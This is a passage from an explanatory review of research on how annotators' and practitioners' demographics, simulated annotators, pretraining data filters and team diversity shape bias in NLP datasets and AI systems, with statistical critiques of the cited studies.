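Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, prompted five open models with every combination of the available demographic characteristics on five tasks. The models' agreement with human annotators usually peaked with one to three characteristics and fell when the prompt included them all. On toxicity, Mistral reached an agreement of 0.323 when the prompt included only whether the person was LGBTQ and which political party they supported, compared with 0.276 with no profile.

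The comparison somewhat favours short profiles. With eight characteristics, there are 56 ways to choose three but only one way to include all eight, and the best of 56 prompts will often beat a single prompt by luck. But luck doesn't explain the whole pattern, because there are 70 ways to choose four characteristics, and none of those prompts beat the best shorter ones for the four models that improved on toxicity.

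For politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographic profile. Adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. For offensiveness, race was the only characteristic that improved agreement, and only for some models. The characteristics that best predicted human labels did not reliably improve the models' predictions, so a practitioner can't choose which to include just by looking at which groups' labels differ.

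### Whom the prompts help and hurt

Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open models rate text for intimacy, offensiveness and politeness, then compared the distribution of each model's ratings with that of each demographic group. When given no demographic profile, most models matched White annotators better than Black annotators, and all of them matched college-educated annotators best when the three tasks were pooled. The racial gap shrank after the researchers adjusted for differences in the number of annotators, but it persisted for models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are.

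Giving these instruction-trained models a demographic profile had almost no effect on average, but it slightly improved their match with the ratings of White annotators and men, and worsened it for Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The match fell most on offensiveness. Telling a model to answer as a Black person lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving another 30% of the predicted ratings one point away from the real ones. For Black women, the match fell by 0.087. A profile improved the average match for every group in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that training is a likely source of the problem.

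The table shows why this happened. It compares, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the overall human average with how far the profile shifted the instruction-trained models' ratings.

| Group | Real difference | Change when the model gets the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | 0.052 | 0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | 0.010 |
| Men | 0.006 | −0.004 |
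| Women | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes of who is easily offended. The figures for women support this, because women's ratings hardly differed from the average. The figures for Black annotators are less conclusive. These ratings come from POPQUORN, where a few dozen Black people rated offensiveness, and the margin of error on their difference from the average is roughly 0.05. The true difference could therefore be as large as the change in the models' predictions. The predictions still matched the ratings less well with the profile, because the models already overestimated how offensive people found the comments and the profile raised their estimates further.

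Without profiles, the models rated emails as less polite than people did, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.58. Adding profiles mostly raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. Asian annotators, for example, rated emails as slightly less polite than average, but their profile made the models rate emails as more polite. A practitioner who saw only the overall improvement could wrongly conclude that the models captured each group's views.

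### Replacing annotators with simulated ones

A thousand simulated annotators cost far less than a thousand real ones, but averaging their labels doesn't reduce error in the same way. The σ²/n rule assumes that annotators' residuals are independent, whereas simulated annotators all come from one model and share its mistakes. If the model overestimates the share of Black readers who would object to a comment by ten percentage points, the estimate from a thousand simulated Black readers will also be about ten points too high.

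A small human panel can be even less accurate. With σ² at 0.16, a random panel of five has an expected squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.01 for the model that is always ten points off. A panel would need 16 people to match that model. So a simulation could in principle estimate a group's view better than the three or five members that many projects recruit. But practitioners can't know whether the model is off by ten points or 30 without asking enough real members of the group, and the groups that are hardest to recruit also have the least data to check against.

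Simulated annotators may also vary too little. Occhipinti and colleagues gave a large Llama model the comment about male politicians and women's bodies, which four women had rated 1, 1, 3 and 5 for offensiveness. When told to answer as a woman, the model assigned an 84% probability to a rating of 1 and almost none to anything above 2. A dataset made from its answers would leave out the views of the two women who found the comment more offensive. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) cite similar findings in *The Ghost Annotator* that models given varied personas still produce less diverse answers than people.

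Lai and colleagues also examined cases in which a model, given no persona, chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. Larger models were more confident than smaller ones in these cases. Such a label is not always wrong, since most of the texts had only five or six annotators and a seventh might have chosen it. But the finding shows that a model's confidence cannot safely replace checking with people.

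None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. Better models may estimate baselines and shifts more accurately, but they can't recover individual differences that a profile doesn't contain. Among the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested, larger ones matched human ratings better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did.

Simulation is more defensible as a way to plan human annotation. A practitioner could use it to find texts that groups might label differently, then pay human annotators to label those, plus a random sample to catch disagreements the model missed. Hu and Collier recommend first running a regression on a small set of human labels to see how much of the variation in labels the annotators' characteristics explain. If they explain only 2% or 3%, elaborate profiles are unlikely to be worth the effort. If practitioners recruit a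 community because its members should have a say in a system that affects them, even a perfectly accurate simulation would not serve that purpose.

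## How practitioners' choices shape a dataset

Annotators, real or simulated, see only the texts that a practitioner gives them, and they sort those texts into categories that a practitioner chose. The largest NLP datasets have no annotators. They consist of billions of web pages used for pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, and practitioners choose which pages to keep mostly by running automatic filters. A filter can apply its makers' assumptions to far more text than any group of annotators could read.

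### Which writers a quality filter keeps

To select web pages for training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI used a classifier trained to distinguish example texts from random web pages. The examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. The more a new page resembled them, the higher its "quality" score and the better its chance of entering the training data. OpenAI's choice of examples therefore implicitly defined good writing.

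In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They matched 968 of the schools to census and school records. The table shows how a school's average score, from 0 to 100, varied with each characteristic, with the others held fixed.

| Comparison | Difference in average score |
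|---|---|
| Entirely rural county and entirely urban county | −6.9 |
| Area where every adult has a degree and area where none does | +5.9 |
| Public school and private school | +1.5 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a city where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $400,000, and another is in a county that is 60% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and homes cost $100,000. The first school's articles would score about 8.5 points higher on average. Still, all the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

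Subject matter had much larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The regression on school characteristics did not include topic or length, so students in wealthy cities may score higher partly because they write longer articles or write more about national politics. Their articles would still be more likely to pass the filter, but a practitioner would need to know the reason to fix the imbalance.

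The scores were also only weakly related to other standards of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended mostly on which question the student had answered.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on a much broader sample of 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. Topic again mattered most. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages under the rebuilt GPT-3 filter retained 38% of news correspondents' pages, while removing the bottom 10% eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower.

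Contrary to what one might expect, nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Geography mattered more for the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages also contained text in another language.

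Practitioners still use quality classifiers, though usually with newer definitions of quality, such as educational value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends classifiers made for English to other languages, using machine-translated text and numerical representations of meaning that are shared across languages. This helps with languages that have no collection of high-quality example texts, but it also means judging writing in those languages by a standard developed for English.

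### What a word blocklist removed

C4 is a collection of English web pages that Google researchers made from a 2019 copy of the web. They discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this step and found that it removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

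They estimated each page's dialect with the same kind of model that Sap and colleagues had used on tweets. The list removed 42% of pages classified as AAE and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages belonged to mostly sexual clusters, while other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small manual check, 36% of the removed pages mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were harmless, so most were the kind of page the list was meant to remove.

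The 42% figure is uncertain. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of AAE, all with some training in linguistics, read pages from C4 that the dialect model had classified as AAE. They found features of AAE in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Much of what the blocklist removed may therefore have been junk that a model trained on tweets misclassified as AAE, and the removal rate for real AAE could be higher or lower than 42%. A separate program that detects grammatical features of AAE found each of them less often after the blocklist was applied, which supports the general conclusion.

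Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters and found that 13 gave lower scores to AAE pages than to White-aligned ones. But they chose AAE pages that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and their own readers had found AAE in fewer than a third of the C4 pages in that range. Some of the low scores may therefore have been justified.

Keeping more AAE text would not guarantee a better dataset either. The readers thought 51% of the C4 pages with AAE features probably did not come from native speakers. Some came from companies imitating AAE in their advertising.

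### Newer audits of filters

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared seven filters by how many mentions of well-known people each removed from samples of the web. It grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries. The table shows four of the filters.

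| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages recommended on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The paper's conclusion that filtering affects women most is true of the blocklist and the toxicity classifier, but the quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. If a practitioner used both the blocklist and the Reddit filter, and the two worked independently, about 54% of mentions of Western men and 64% of mentions of Western women would remain. Stranisci and Hardmeier set the quality filters aside because those filters do not reliably remove harmful text. That is reasonable for a study of harm reduction, but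 not for estimating who ends up in a dataset.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, reports that among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages don't measure how many of all sentences mentioning either group the blocklist would remove.

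Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the figure would probably be lower for flagged text in general.

None of these audits compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text, so they show what filtering removes from the dataset but not how it affects the model. Filtering also has benefits. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* describes earlier work which found that a small, well-chosen part of the data can be enough to train a strong model. Outsiders can only audit filters that developers publish. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports, those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention how their developers filtered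 out harmful text.

### Categories, questions and disagreement

Practitioners also decide which kinds of problem a label can describe. Stranisci and colleagues ran three safety classifiers on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Of the sentences that Meta's Llama Guard labeled unsafe, 69% fell under intellectual property or privacy. For MD-Judge, an academic model, 75% fell under a category covering toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 23% of its unsafe labels. The three classifiers were about the same size, so their different categories are a likely reason for the contrast, although their training data also differed.

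The wording of a question can matter as much as the list of categories. The two students were asked whether they would remove each sentence, and what harm could follow from keeping it and from removing it. If they had been asked only whether the sentence was toxic, with no reminder that removal can do harm, they might have kept fewer sentences.

Practitioners also limit who can annotate through their recruitment criteria. Requiring fluent English and residence in the United States, as Suvarna and colleagues did, excludes most of the world. Finally, practitioners decide what to do when annotators disagree. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven major conferences, argue that the field mistakenly treats disagreement as technical noise. Settling disagreements by majority vote can erase a minority's reading even if the practitioner recruited a diverse pool.

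### NLPositionality

If practitioners' choices favour some groups, the finished labels should match those groups' judgements better than other groups'. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *NLPositionality* by asking volunteers from around the world to relabel parts of two existing datasets. "Positionality" is a social science term for how people's background and experience shape their views.

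The volunteers came through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in unpaid experiments to learn about themselves. After labelling, they could compare their answers with those of other people and AI systems. In all, 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 ratings.

One task used 300 short descriptions of behaviour from the Social Chemistry dataset, such as "Telling a woman what to do." Volunteers rated how socially acceptable each behaviour was. In the other task, volunteers judged whether each of 300 texts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, was hate speech. The researchers chose items likely to divide people.

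For each group, Santy and colleagues averaged the members' ratings of each item and calculated the correlation between these averages and the dataset's own labels. A correlation of 1 means the group's averages rise and fall exactly in line with the labels. The table shows the groups with the highest and lowest correlations.

| Characteristic | Social Chemistry, highest | Social Chemistry, lowest | Dynahate, highest | Dynahate, lowest |
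|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where they had lived longest | English-speaking countries, 0.76 | Latin America, 0.45 | English-speaking countries, 0.70 | Catholic Europe, 0.32 |
| First language | English, 0.76 | Other, 0.62 | English, 0.70 | Other, 0.46 |
| Ethnicity | White, 0.73 | Native American, 0.59 | White, 0.69 | Native American, 0.23 |
| Education | College, 0.74 | Professional school, 0.53 | College, 0.66 | Less than high school, 0.37 |
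| Age | 20–30, 0.74 | Over 80, 0.52 | 20–30, 0.65 | 30–40, 0.48 |

Non-binary volunteers also agreed with the labels less than men or women did. The researchers conclude that the datasets align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people.

#### Small groups and noisy averages

Some of these gaps probably come from differences in the number of ratings. People who had lived longest in English-speaking countries supplied 73% of the social acceptability ratings, or about 28 per item. People from Latin America supplied 281 ratings, fewer than one per item. The larger group's averages are steadier, so they would correlate better with almost anything, as in the comparison of POPQUORN with older offensiveness scores.

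A standard formula gives a rough correction. If members of a group agree with one another at level α, and k of them rate each item, the correlation is too low by a factor of about

√(kα / (1 + (k − 1)α))

Dividing the reported correlation by this factor estimates what the correlation would be if the group had supplied unlimited ratings. The table gives these estimates for Social Chemistry.

| Group | Ratings per item | Agreement within group | Reported correlation | Corrected correlation |
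|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language English | 24.5 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Other first language | 7.2 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| White | 10.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

After the correction, the gap between White and Black volunteers disappears, while most of the gap between native and non-native speakers of English remains. The correction is approximate, especially for a group with so few ratings, but it suggests that the language result is much firmer than the race result. Small groups can also produce high correlations by chance. The highest correlation with Dynahate for any country of residence was 0.77, for West and South Asia, from just 21 ratings.

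#### Resemblance and its causes

Even a reliable gap would show only whose judgements a dataset resembles. Santy and colleagues did not compare datasets whose makers had different backgrounds, so they can't tell whether the makers' identity caused the resemblance. It could also come from the original annotators. Dynahate's annotators were mostly White, British and aged 18 to 29, which fits the results fairly well. Social Chemistry fits less well, because its annotators were largely in their thirties but people in their twenties matched its labels better.

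The texts are a third possibility, because they are in English and someone who misses an idiom will give a different rating whatever their values. Testing the effect of practitioners' identity would require teams from different backgrounds to build datasets for the same purpose, with the same budget and access to the same annotators.

The participants volunteered, so they may not represent their groups. As with D3CODE's online survey panels, this could make differences between countries look smaller than they are.

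The study also compared the volunteers with AI systems, including GPT-4. GPT-4's answers on social acceptability again matched those of people from English-speaking countries well (0.74). Occhipinti and colleagues later tested open models, though not as a replication, and most of those models also matched White annotators better than Black annotators, partly because the groups differed in size.

### What practitioners think about annotator diversity

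Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. The practitioners had thought about annotator diversity in some depth but rarely designed their data collection around it. They blamed practical obstacles, such as being unable to see whom a contractor hired. Some also saw diversity as a source of bias, or as variation they needed to correct.

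The samples are small, and people's explanations of their own inaction may be incomplete. But the findings are consistent with how rarely papers report annotators' demographics. They also suggest that hiring a more diverse team of practitioners might change little if an outside company still chose the annotators.

### Annotators' bias or clients' power?

Most research on annotator identity assumes that labels reflect annotators' own views. Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that researchers should pay less attention to bias and more to power. In their view, annotators mostly do what clients tell them, because clients write the instructions and decide whether to accept the work.

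*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) reports that clients' instructions already contained one-sided views, including racist, sexist and xenophobic ones. If so, the usual remedy, controlling workers' prejudices, targets the wrong people. An earlier related study, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), examined image labeling for computer vision. The argument may apply less well to descriptive annotation.

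Two experiments described earlier are evidence that instructions matter. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement, and Sap and colleagues' note about dialect lowered "offensive to anyone" answers by 9 percentage points, a larger change than many of the differences between demographic groups. That comparison is only suggestive, however, because the studies used different texts and questions.

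A direct test would vary both the instructions and the annotators. For example, a company and members of a targeted group could each write instructions for labelling the same posts. Researchers would recruit one pool of annotators from the group and one from outside it, then randomly assign each annotator one of the two sets of instructions. If both pools call 40% of posts toxic under the company's instructions and 25% under the group's, the difference comes from the instructions. If group members call 40% toxic and outsiders 25% under either set, it comes from the annotators. The effects could also interact, such as when the pools differ only if the instructions are vague.

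Researchers could test the role of power by telling half of the annotators that they will lose pay if their labels differ from the client's. If the gap between the pools shrinks in that half, annotators are hiding their disagreement to protect their income. Datasets from workplaces that dock pay this way would then show small group differences even if people's opinions differed widely.

Even if clients have power over a dataset, identity could still matter, because a client's instructions may reflect the client's own background. In that case, the identity of practitioners would matter more than that of annotators. Testing this would require experiments on practitioners.

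### Datasets built by the communities concerned

Some projects give the people concerned control over these decisions. Masakhane, an organisation of researchers working on African languages, promotes what it calls participatory research. Dodge and colleagues describe this as including everyone the work needs, such as people from the countries where a language is spoken. One result is MasakhaNER, a dataset for training systems to find names of people, places and organisations in African-language text.

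HESEIA, a dataset published in 2025, applies a similar idea to testing language models for social bias. Ivetta and colleagues designed it with schools in Latin America, according to the reference in *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025). People who live in a region can supply stereotypes that a team elsewhere would not know to look for, much as native speakers supplied search terms for AfriHate.

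Communities can also choose sources for pretraining. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe how the makers of ROOTS, the training data for the language model BLOOM, held events where language communities listed websites to include. These lists replace a general definition of quality with many local judgements. Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit tested seven filters but not this method, so it does not show whether the method keeps a fairer mix of text.

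There are good reasons to expect such datasets to be better, but much less direct evidence that they are. Santy and colleagues recommend specialised datasets like MasakhaNER without comparing them with outsiders' work on the same task, and AfriHate lacks such a comparison too. Where outsiders can't read the language, a comparison may hardly be necessary, because they could not have made a usable dataset.

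For a dataset like HESEIA, a fair comparison would have a community team and an outside team write the same number of test items with the same time and money. People from the region who did not know which team wrote an item could then judge whether it described a stereotype they recognised. Counting how often language models fail items in each set would not be enough, since bad writing can also cause a model to fail an item.

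## Whether diverse development teams build fairer systems

If practitioners' choices shape datasets, teams with more varied backgrounds might make fairer ones. Researchers and government agencies often recommend diverse teams for this reason. However, much of the evidence is about what people in the industry believe, and the most direct experiment only partly supports the idea.

### The case for diverse teams

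*Empower Diversity in AI Development*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM by four academics, argues that developers with similar backgrounds make similar misjudgements and risk building them into AI systems. For example, a team whose members all have similar skin tones may overlook how facial recognition works on people with other skin tones. The column recommends that teams mirror the make-up of the people their system will affect, and argues that technical fixes to data and algorithms can't deal with these biases effectively.

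The column cites an article in Forbes for its central claim that a lack of diversity worsens bias, and another Forbes article for the general benefits of diversity. (It also links to a supplement on earlier research.)

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, publishes a guide for project managers called *Diverse Team*. Its summary says that a diverse team can "effectively eliminate bias", but the main text says only that such a team can reduce it. The guide also warns that diverse teams may communicate less well and have more conflicts. Its examples include diversity programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI's work with outside experts to test ChatGPT. None of them compares the fairness of systems built by different teams.

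The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues more cautiously in its *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, that people in diverse teams share their ideas and assumptions more openly, which gives them more chances to notice problems. NIST's definition of diversity includes discipline, experience and expertise as well as demographics, so an all-male team of a linguist, a lawyer and an engineer would be diverse in some respects.

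NIST may soon remove this advice. According to a notice on its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is in progress. That political decision is not evidence about whether diverse teams build fairer systems.

Diversity could help in two different ways. A woman might notice bias against women that a man would miss, so her work would be fairer even if she did it alone. Or men and women might make equally serious mistakes about different things, so they would do equally well alone but better together.

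### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program to predict people's maths ability from biographical details like those on a job application. The data came from an international survey of adult skills that included a standardised test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in its training data, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

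The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions.

| Training data | Help for the engineer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None | The baseline for the other conditions |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Unrepresentative | A reminder that bias was possible | Better accuracy, mainly because predictions varied less, not because they were less biased |
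| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short guide to correcting the data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the study's public registration, describes the unrepresentative data as a "dataset of convenience" that fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. Suppose men and women both average 250 points in the population, but the women in the training data average only 230 because of how the data was collected. A program that learns from this data will tend to underestimate women even if its author has no prejudice against them. The guide explained ways to correct for such gaps, much as Eckman and colleagues' method reweights annotators to match a population.

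The researchers measured bias by comparing predictions with real scores and by changing only the gender on otherwise identical applications. Changing the gender would miss the bias of a program that did not use gender but predicted lower scores for people in mostly female occupations, because its prediction would stay the same. Comparing predictions with real scores can detect this kind of bias.

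Engineers had a good reason to correct the data, because students' grades and freelancers' bonuses depended on how accurate their programs were for a representative population. In ordinary projects, developers often test a model on data with the same gaps as the training data, so they may never find out that it works badly for some people.

Cowgill and colleagues found that most of the bias came from the training data. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who had it put in more effort and responded more to incentives. The researchers tried to make the data's flaws realistic, but they chose how serious to make them, and milder flaws would have caused less of the bias. The results therefore don't mean that data always matters more than the people who use it.

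The benefit of the guide is also less certain than the benefit of better data. The researchers assigned the guide at random, but they couldn't control who understood it, and the engineers who did may have been more skilled to begin with.

### Whose programs were less biased?

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs, or that engineers with low scores on an implicit association test about gender and careers did. The test infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words.

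This result is less precise than the 8.2 million predictions make it look, because the number of people matters most when comparing groups, as it does with annotators who each rate many comments. About 29% of the engineers, or roughly 116, were women, and about 5%, or roughly 20, were Black or Latino.

If the researchers had one bias score for each engineer and compared the groups across all four conditions, they would detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between men and women about 80% of the time. The difference between Black and Latino engineers and everyone else would have to be about 0.64 standard deviations for them to detect it as often. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large advantage for women at this task, but very weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers. It's also unclear whether "minority" included the Asian engineers, who made up about two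 thirds of the sample.

Even the result for women might not apply to other tasks. Women and men in a machine learning course learn the same techniques, and this assignment gave them little chance to use anything else they knew.

### How equally biased engineers can make a better team

Cowgill and colleagues also found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, particularly if they were men. If one man's program overestimated a person's score, another man's program was likely to overestimate it too. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men's programs.

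The reason is a standard result in statistics. Suppose that two programs are equally accurate, that their errors e₁ and e₂ each have variance σ², and that the correlation between the errors is ρ. The error of the average prediction is (e₁ + e₂)/2, and its variance is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If ρ is 1, both programs always make the same errors and the second adds nothing. If ρ is 0, averaging halves the variance.

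The researchers' four-page summary does not include the correlations, but if ρ were 0.8 for two men and 0.6 for a man and a woman, the variance would be 0.9σ² for the two men and 0.8σ² for the mixed pair, which is 11% lower. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 6%.

Adding more men would not make up the difference. With n equally correlated programs, the variance of the average is

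σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

As n grows, this approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.8, the variance for even a thousand men would be slightly above 0.8σ², which is the variance for one man and one woman.

A more accurate team is not necessarily fairer. Suppose every program underestimates women by 5 points on average, and its remaining errors have a variance of 100. Its mean squared error is the square of the average underestimate plus the variance, or 25 + 100 = 125.

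| Prediction for women | Average underestimate | Variance of remaining errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 5 points | 100 | 125 |
| Average of two men | 5 points | 90 | 115 |
| Average of a man and a woman | 5 points | 80 | 105 |

The mixed pair is the most accurate, but it still underestimates women by 5 points. Averaging reduces this bias only if one of the programs is less biased or biased in the opposite direction, and Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women's or minority engineers' programs were less biased. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mixed teams reduce random errors than that they reduce bias. Random errors still matter, because one could keep a capable person from getting a job.

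The calculation also assumes that both programs are equally accurate. If the woman's program had errors with a standard deviation above about 11.2 points, compared with 10 for each man's, the mixed pair would do worse than the two men. The same would be true of a man's program that was less accurate but made different errors.

Gender is only a rough guide to which engineers will make different errors. Once the engineers have written their programs, a practitioner can measure how strongly the programs' errors correlate on test data and combine the programs that complement each other best, regardless of who wrote them.

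The technology news site VentureBeat misreported the study and later corrected its headline and text. The article's web address still contains the original claim that white men are the worst. In the corrected text, VentureBeat explains that individuals were about equally biased regardless of race or gender, but then concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". The study found that the engineers' errors were correlated, and as the table shows, errors can partly cancel out while a shared bias stays the same.

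### From maths scores to language datasets

The experiment used tables of biographical data to predict maths test scores, so every prediction could be checked against an actual score, and engineers could not improve their predictions by disputing what the test should measure. Judgements about hate speech often have no right answer, and people who design a toxicity dataset have to decide what counts as toxic.

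The engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment also had no say in data collection, the stage where practitioners' backgrounds seem most likely to matter. The training data caused most of the bias in the experiment, but in a real project the team may be responsible for its training data, so "biased data" and "biased programmers" may not be separate explanations.

Combining two people's knowledge can also do more than averaging their predictions. Suppose two practitioners are listing slurs to search for, and each knows 60 of the 100 relevant terms. Their combined list has 70 terms if they have 50 in common, and 80 if they have only 40 in common. With the extra terms, the dataset could include abuse against groups it would otherwise have missed, which would correct a bias and not just reduce random error. Demographic differences help in this way only if they bring different knowledge.

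About 80% of the participants were students in a university machine learning bootcamp, who had an average of 1.2 years of work experience and did the task as graded homework. The researchers had registered a plan to recruit 264 students and 200 freelancers, but they recruited only 60 freelancers, who had an average of 3.9 years of experience. The results therefore depend more on beginners than the researchers had intended. Still, 31% of the bootcamp participants had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company.

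The registration included a comparison of male engineers with the other engineers, but its public text does not mention correlated errors, so another study should check the finding about them before companies rely on it. Cowgill's CV from May 2026 lists the experiment only as a 2020 conference paper (Cowgill, 2026).

The experiment also took place in 2019, before AI coding assistants were common. If engineers now rely on the same assistant, their errors may be more alike regardless of gender, and averaging would then help less.

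Finally, the researchers estimated team performance by averaging the work of people who had worked separately, but members of a real team talk to one another. One person might point out a problem that everyone else then fixes, which would improve the team's work more than averaging suggests. Or the others might defer to a manager, and a mixed team would then produce much the same system as the manager would alone.

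To study these effects, researchers would need to assign people to teams at random and treat each team as one observation. They would need about 63 mixed-gender pairs and 63 same-gender pairs, or 252 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take almost 1,600 people. Having every pair build a language dataset would cost far more than basing the study on homework.

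### What AI professionals report

Park (2025) analysed a survey of AI professionals in Silicon Valley and found that they reported less AI bias when their teams had more diverse values. Demographic diversity alone made no significant difference to the bias they reported or to efforts to reduce it. Park describes the findings as preliminary.

This fits the finding that annotators' attitudes often predict their labels better than their race or gender does. But if the analysis controlled for value diversity, it could have hidden part of the effect of demographic diversity, just as controlling for annotators' attitudes can hide an effect of their identity. The demographic result could also arise because the companies differed little in their demographics. If hardly any respondents worked with Black colleagues, for instance, the survey could not show what difference such colleagues make.

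A different weakness of the result for values is that the same people described both their workplace and its products. Someone who likes their employer may describe it as open to different values and also believe its systems are fair. This would produce a correlation even if value diversity had no effect on the systems.

Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, surveyed practitioners about their views and their employers' practices. Most considered diversity and inclusion essential for reducing bias, and respondents widely agreed that diverse teams contribute to ethical and trustworthy systems. Their employers applied these ideas inconsistently. The obstacles included a shortage of people from marginalised groups, a lack of openness within organisations, and limited awareness among people early in their careers. Kapania and colleagues found a similar gap between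 what practitioners believed and what they did in interviews about annotator diversity.

Malik and colleagues also say empirical evidence has shown that uniform teams can embed discrimination in AI systems. They cite, among other works, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of facial recognition, which measured how accurately commercial systems classified people with different skin tones but did not compare systems by who had built them. Elsewhere, Malik and colleagues describe the same study as showing the consequences of datasets that lack diversity.

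Interviews can provide more detail about how diversity might help. de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 people from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included work on education, accessibility and facial recognition. From the interviews, the researchers identified six roles for diversity:

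- bringing in different perspectives that help people identify bias
- encouraging empathy with users
- addressing systemic discrimination
- supporting inclusive decisions
- acting as a safeguard against bias
- broadening how people think about problems

The company has more than 70 development teams, and the researchers chose four projects partly because their members were available and the company would let them talk. They also asked what role team diversity plays in identifying and reducing bias, a question that assumes it plays one. The interviews are useful for learning how people think diversity helps, but they can't show how often it does.

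People who work in a diverse team may remember a colleague who spotted a problem, but they usually can't know whether a less diverse team would have spotted it too. They are even less likely to know about the problems that everyone missed. Diverse teams may also work for companies that spend more on testing, and the testing could be what makes their systems fairer. Many people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that diversity made no difference.

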